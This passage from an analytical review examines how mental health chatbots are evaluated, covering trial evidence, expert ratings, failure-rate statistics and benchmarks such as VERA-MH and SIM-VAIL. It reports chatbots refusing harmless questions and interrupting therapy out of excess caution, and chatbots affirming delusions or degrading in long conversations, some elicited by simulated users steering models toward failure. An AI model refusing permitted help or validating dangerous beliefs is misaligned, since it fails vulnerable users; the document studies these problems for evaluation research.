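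Other reviews also find more benefit for depression than for anxiety, or more reliable benefit from older designs. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations across ten trials on depression, but almost none (0.03) across eight trials on anxiety. Among adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found the most reliable reduction in depression with chatbots that select replies from a prepared stock. Generative chatbots had a potentially large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Raters would probably judge their replies more fluent and personal, but that would not show that these chatbots help users more.

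Averages like these can also hide the effect of the comparison group. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews often combined trials with different kinds of comparison, some harder to beat than others. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks had lower anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy, a much harder comparison than a waiting list.

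Most of these trials test whether having a chatbot is better than not having one. Testing whether a better model leads to better outcomes requires trials that compare one chatbot with another. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies directly compare even these two types. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) did compare chatbots, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But it was a pilot study with about 60 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least half a standard deviation, which is more than most chatbots achieve against a waiting list.

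### Ratings and symptoms in the same users

The trials and reviews described here include no study that had experts rate individual chatbot replies and then tested whether those ratings predicted symptom change in the people who received the replies. These sources came from a general search for chatbot trials, not a systematic search for this kind of study, so one may exist.

Most studies have either expert ratings or outcomes for real users, but not both. For example, in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated a GPT-4o chatbot with clinical experts and artificial users, so they could not measure whether it reduced depression.

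The nearest thing to a full test is a study of Ash, a chatbot trained on therapy records. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, although the researchers classed 57% of users as not responding. The study had no comparison group and left out anyone who never completed a follow-up questionnaire, so the fall is weak evidence of Ash's own effect.

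Users rated their alliance with Ash after two weeks. Those ratings accounted for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% of the variation in anxiety at week six, or correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33. These correlations are close to the 0.28 that Flückiger and colleagues found for human therapists and have the same weakness, because people who already felt better by the second week may have rated Ash higher. The ratings also reflect users' opinions of two weeks of conversations, whereas a developer's experts typically judge one reply to a stranger.

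In the student trial that ReachMD describes, a stronger alliance with the chatbot was likewise associated with more use and, indirectly, with improvement. But use alone doesn't reliably indicate how users fare. Among the Ash users who improved, heavier users improved more. In the Rosie trial, the heaviest users were more anxious than the others, perhaps because worried parents ask more questions.

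Hull and colleagues also used a language model to identify ten kinds of technique in Ash's conversations. Clinicians checked 44 examples in which the model had found a technique and confirmed 41 of them. Ash validated the user's feelings in 97% of stretches of conversation, so a rubric that awarded a point for validation would have given nearly everyone the same score.

Ash varied its use of other techniques by user. It more often encouraged people with severe depression to turn to friends and family, and more often offered calming exercises to people with severe anxiety. Human therapists adapt to their clients in a similar way, and this matching would distort any simple correlation between a technique and recovery. Hull and colleagues did not report such correlations, and they say further study is needed on whether the matching affects outcomes.

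Researchers could partly test whether expert ratings of single replies predict how users fare, without recruiting new participants. Luettgau and colleagues have conversations and follow-up scores for about 2,190 people. If the participants' consent allows it, clinicians could rate one reply from each conversation without knowing how the person fared. That sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06. If the ratings were as unreliable as those of the Stanford psychiatrists, an observed correlation of 0.06 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.15. In the Ash study, which has conversations from 286 people, the true correlation would have to be about 0.4 to have the same chance of being detected.

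Kirk's trial might suit this test even better, because its five versions were designed to differ and would give clinicians real differences to rate. Each person had about 20 conversations, so clinicians could rate several replies per person to reduce noise. The researchers could then check whether people who used the version clinicians rated highest ended up any healthier than people who used the version users liked best.

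## What single-response ratings show about harm

Expert ratings may detect dangerous replies even if they can't predict recovery. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself on Friday, and it replies that he has clearly thought it through and that his family will understand. A clinician can give that reply the lowest score without knowing what the man did, just as a hospital can dismiss a surgeon for operating drunk even if the patient recovers.

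To conclude from cases like this that ratings can show whether a model is safe, one has to accept four claims:

1. Some replies are unacceptable whatever happens afterwards.
2. Experts recognise these replies.
3. If a model produces them, testing will reveal it.
4. A model that avoids them does its users less harm.

Claim 1 is about proper conduct, so it doesn't need outcome data. The other claims are factual, and the evidence for them is uneven.

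### Whether experts recognise dangerous replies

Clinicians agree well when they only have to check for something specific. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Two psychologists read 343 of them and decided whether the user had mentioned suicide or self-harm and, if so, whether Ash had offered crisis resources. They agreed in 97% of cases. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker.

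Clinicians agree much less about how dangerous a reply is. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 doctors to rate exchanges from simulated conversations on a scale from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful). Each exchange consisted of one user message and the chatbot's reply. Two doctors' scores for the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, even after the team adjusted for some doctors being stricter than others. The Stanford psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. But the 27 doctors rated exchanges from the whole range of severity, including many middling ones, and they may agree more about the very worst.

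Reese et al. and OpenAI set opposite standards for whether a safe reply should contradict a frightened user's delusion, but probably every clinician would object if a chatbot confirmed the delusion.

### What 630 clean replies would show

OpenAI's clinicians used a sample of 630 to compare its models on suicide and self-harm. Suppose they had found no undesired replies from the newer one. If a model fails at a rate p, and each reply is an independent draw, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

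p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If raters find no failures in a sample of replies, statisticians estimate the 95% upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of replies, which they call the rule of three. With 630 replies, the limit is about 0.5%, so the developer still couldn't be confident that the model never fails. Roughly 1.35 million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT in a week. If each received one reply and 0.5% of the replies failed, more than 6,000 people would get a bad one.

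The developer would need 30,000 clean replies to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. The limit also assumes that raters notice every failure. If they catch only 80%, finding no failures in 630 replies is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

Many users receive far more than one reply. At a failure rate of 0.5%, someone who received 100 replies would have a 39% chance of getting at least one bad reply if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in practice, so fewer people would get a bad reply, but those who did would get several.

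Asking a model the same questions many times gives less evidence of its safety than asking as many different questions. Stamatis and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a published test on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and all 2,000 of its replies were safe, but they came from 20 prompts with 100 replies each. The result is strong evidence about those 20 prompts, but if they are a random sample of similar requests, the model could still fail on up to about 14% of the others. In another test, with 10 prompts about suicide and self-harm, an LLM judge classed 29% of the same model's replies as harmful.

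### Hard tests and ordinary use

Failure rates on deliberately hard tests, such as OpenAI's, can be far higher than in ordinary use. For example, if a model fails in 10% of hard conversations and 0.01% of easy ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is hard, its overall failure rate is about 0.02%. That is 500 times lower than its rate on the hard test. To calculate the overall rate, a developer has to know how common hard conversations are. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but says such rare messages are difficult to detect and count.

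Stamatis and colleagues argue that tests greatly overstate how often Ash fails in practice. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, an LLM judge classed 0.4% of Ash's replies as harmful. In the 20,000 real conversations, the psychologists found no cases of suicide risk where Ash had failed to provide crisis resources, and three mentions of self-injury where it had failed to do so (0.015%).

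But most of those 20,000 people weren't talking about suicide or self-harm. A language model flagged 800 conversations that may have involved such risk, and three failures in 800 is 0.38%, almost the same as the test result. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the test counted harmful content while the psychologists looked for missing crisis resources. Ash also had an extra safety system in real use that the researchers switched off for the test. Nobody read the conversations the model didn't flag, so the true number of failures could be higher.

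### When every reply passes

Some harms may not appear in any one reply. In an invented three-week conversation, an office worker named Daniel tells a chatbot that his colleagues went quiet when he walked in. The chatbot answers that this sounds uncomfortable and that anyone might have noticed it. A few days later, his manager moves a meeting without telling him. The chatbot says that being left out is frustrating and suggests keeping a clear written record of what happens.

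By the second week, Daniel has 14 entries and has been reading them at two in the morning. He asks the chatbot to help put them in order, and it arranges them by date and person. Then he says he would rather not discuss work with his sister any more. The chatbot replies that he can choose whom he confides in, and offers to go through the notes with him tomorrow.

A clinician could pass each of these replies on its own. They are kind, practical and respectful of his choices, and none says that his colleagues are plotting against him. But together they help him collect evidence for a frightening belief and never offer another explanation, while he loses sleep and stops talking to his sister.

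Signs of risk can also be spread across conversations. For example, a user might mention on Monday that she has found a new home for her cat, then ask in a separate chat on Thursday how to close a bank account. Each message is ordinary on its own, and the chatbot can answer both helpfully, but a friend who heard both might ask whether she was all right.

Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that much of the harm clinicians now see develops this way, through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, often without any overtly unsafe text. This is a clinician's viewpoint based largely on reported cases, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but it does explain how a model could pass thousands of single-response ratings and still harm someone.

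### VERA-MH

The obvious remedy is to rate the whole conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) introduced a free benchmark that does this for suicide risk. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays a person who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test responds, and an LLM judge rates the conversation on five points: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, stays supportive and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The judge rates each point as "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm".

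*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested the benchmark against clinicians' ratings of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and the main LLM judge agreed with their majority verdict at 0.81. The clinicians agreed with one another (0.77) far more than doctors did on single exchanges, but Spring Health's clinicians also had a detailed rubric, training and regular feedback.

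The chatbots almost always noticed signs of risk, and clinicians recorded a failure in only 1.5% of ratings on that point. But when clinicians rated whether the chatbot clarified if the person was suicidal or unsafe, they recorded a failure 53% of the time. They can't fairly judge this from one reply, because the chatbot might ask in its next message.

The clinicians agreed strongly overall, but when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (63 of 229 disagreements). The scoring rule makes such splits more likely because one serious fault is enough to make an otherwise excellent conversation count as harmful. The four LLM judges tested missed 15% to 23% of the "high potential for harm" verdicts. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so clinicians elsewhere might apply the rubric differently.

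### SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, an audit that covers a wider range of problems than VERA-MH. A language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a strong fear of abandonment. The user also has one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or making it a substitute for other people. The team ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An LLM judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

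Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.0), followed by GPT-5 (3.0), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company. Some of the rise may have occurred because the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, cautions against treating the results as estimates of how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use.

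The team's data partly contradict its conclusion that filters which check one response at a time largely miss this kind of harm. The judge that scored individual exchanges saw only one message and the reply to it. The average of these scores correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, though both judges were Claude models, which may have raised the correlation. At least 518 of the 810 conversations included a reply that scored 7 or more by itself.

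Someone rating single replies could therefore have caught many of these problems if they had seen replies from the middle of a conversation, which a test made up of opening messages doesn't include. For most of SIM-VAIL's failures, which replies raters see may matter more than whether they see the whole conversation. Raters who see only single replies would still miss the problems in conversations like Daniel's.

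The team also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the unaltered version. One bad reply therefore seems to make others more likely, but the effect is small, and it is an effect on the chatbot's later replies, not on anyone's health.

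### OpenAI's tests of long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI published a test that Morrin describes as 40 turns long. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more consistent.

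OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. In its announcement, it didn't specify whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If it meant replies, a 40-turn conversation of this kind could contain two bad replies on average.

In May 2026, OpenAI described a way to connect warning signs from separate chats. A model writes short notes about earlier messages that suggest serious danger, and ChatGPT can consult the notes for a limited time. The notes might help ChatGPT recognise the woman's question about her bank account as a possible warning. OpenAI reports that in tests of suicide and self-harm conversations, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. As with its October 2025 figures, it doesn't give the starting rates.

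The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as a threat or to overlook a real threat.

### What simulated users leave out

A language model playing a suicidal person has no later outcomes to measure, such as lost sleep, a call to a friend or a hospital admission. Morrin adds that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

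Simulated users also often don't talk like real ones. Clinicians rated the realism of VERA-MH's users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average, and found the users repetitive. The designers told some users to be guarded and others to be open, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. This matters because guarded people are the hardest to help. Doctors found SIM-VAIL's messages more convincing, rating them 4.2 out of 5, but they judged one message at a time.

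Real users do things a designer might never think of. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who invented a code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and how close they were to it. The separate safety system missed the code when it came up later, but Ash recognised it and offered crisis resources.

The simulated conversations are also short, ending after ten turns in SIM-VAIL and 20 in the VERA-MH validation. By contrast, Morrin describes a 16-year-old who sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health over several months before he died by suicide. None of VERA-MH's simulated users is under 18. SIM-VAIL tested models without the memory and extra safety systems that a company may add to its app, so the real products could be safer or more dangerous than the models it tested.

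### Replies that look safe and fail the user

A developer can reduce dangerous replies by making a chatbot refuse more often, but on some tests even pointless refusals improve its score. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash 30 questions related to suicide and counted how often it answered directly. It did so 11% of the time, compared with 54 to 68% for three versions of GPT-5, and they present this low rate as a sign of safety. But Ash answered directly only 5% of the time on questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. In the next group, which included a question about how to help a suicidal friend, it answered directly 27% of the time.

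Some people in distress describe refusals as rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the possible damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm". In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a young person who self-injured recalls needing to talk about it and finding that therapy chatbots wouldn't. Morrin compares a hard refusal to a therapist walking out of the room, and notes that patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse. Morrin accepts that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Patients who are doing badly may be more likely to leave therapy.

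Referral is less abrupt, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone gets help. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a survey of people who had taken an online test for suicidal thoughts. Of 1,083 people with severe thoughts who explained why they were unlikely to contact the helpline, 259 believed that talking to a counsellor wouldn't work. A chatbot that only repeats the number doesn't address that belief. VERA-MH marks down chatbots that ignore a person's reasons for not seeking help.

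Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that earlier tests had not examined what chatbots do when the user says no. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a standard referral may protect the developer from liability while discouraging a teenager who is opening up for the first time.

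Users' annoyance does not prove harm, however. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), some people found generic referrals dismissive, but one later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send them for help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had used AI in a crisis, one respondent was frustrated by repeated advice to call a helpline and went to sleep without calling. Sixteen per cent of respondents reported simply going to sleep afterwards. The researchers treat this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though they consider it less desirable than a positive step such as seeking support.

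Caution can also interfere with treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 moments from conversations in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients describe a traumatic memory and stay with the distress. In one example, a client relives a car crash, and a therapist following the protocol would just ask how distressed the client is. Two of the models told the client that they were safe and should take a slow breath, and one of these also mentioned emergency services. Both replies sound kind but interrupt the exposure that is meant to help.

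The study included no patients, so it doesn't establish that such replies harm them. Its three LLM judges also agreed poorly about whether replies were appropriate (a kappa of 0.27). The study didn't compare any model before and after safety training, so it can't show that the training caused the problem. Someone reliving an assault alone at night, with no therapist, might need the calming that the judges marked down.

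One of the three failures in the Ash conversations shows how a safety rating can conflict with a user's own account. The user wanted to cut themselves, and Ash talked with them without giving a hotline number. The psychologists recorded that crisis resources were missing, but the user wrote afterwards that they felt much better and that the urge had gone. One comment can't show that leaving out the number was wise, and the user might have been in danger again that evening. But a rating based only on whether the number appeared would have missed the improvement the user reported.

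### Ratings and real events

Very little evidence links rated safety to real harm. Morrin describes three cases from 2025 in which people died after long exchanges with ChatGPT that allegedly included encouragement, instructions or agreement with paranoid beliefs. These cases are a strong reason to prevent such replies, but they can't show how often harm follows such replies, because nobody has counted the people who received similar replies and came to no harm, or those who died after receiving careful ones.

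*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* reports three patients who said their suicidal thoughts worsened after they used a chatbot. Several patients found its replies dismissive. With so few people and no comparison group, the audit can't distinguish the chatbot's effect from that of an illness that was already getting worse. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed its users, but only 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. The VERA-MH validation had no real users, and its researchers don't yet know whether the scores predict what happens to people.

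Morrin proposes asking people to donate their conversations and, with their consent, linking these to hospital records. Such a study would need many participants. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 users who mention suicide makes an attempt within a month, that a dangerous reply triples that risk, and that 1% of these users receive one. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 4,000 people who had received a dangerous reply, which means collecting records from about 400,000 users who mentioned suicide. People at the greatest risk may also have the longest and most difficult conversations, which produce more bad replies, so bad replies could be correlated with suicide attempts even if the replies had no effect.

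A developer could avoid this problem by first releasing a safer model to a random half of users. But in the same example, eliminating every dangerous reply would prevent 20 attempts per million users, lowering the rate from 1,020 to 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the trial would need about 40 million people in each group, all of whom had mentioned suicide.
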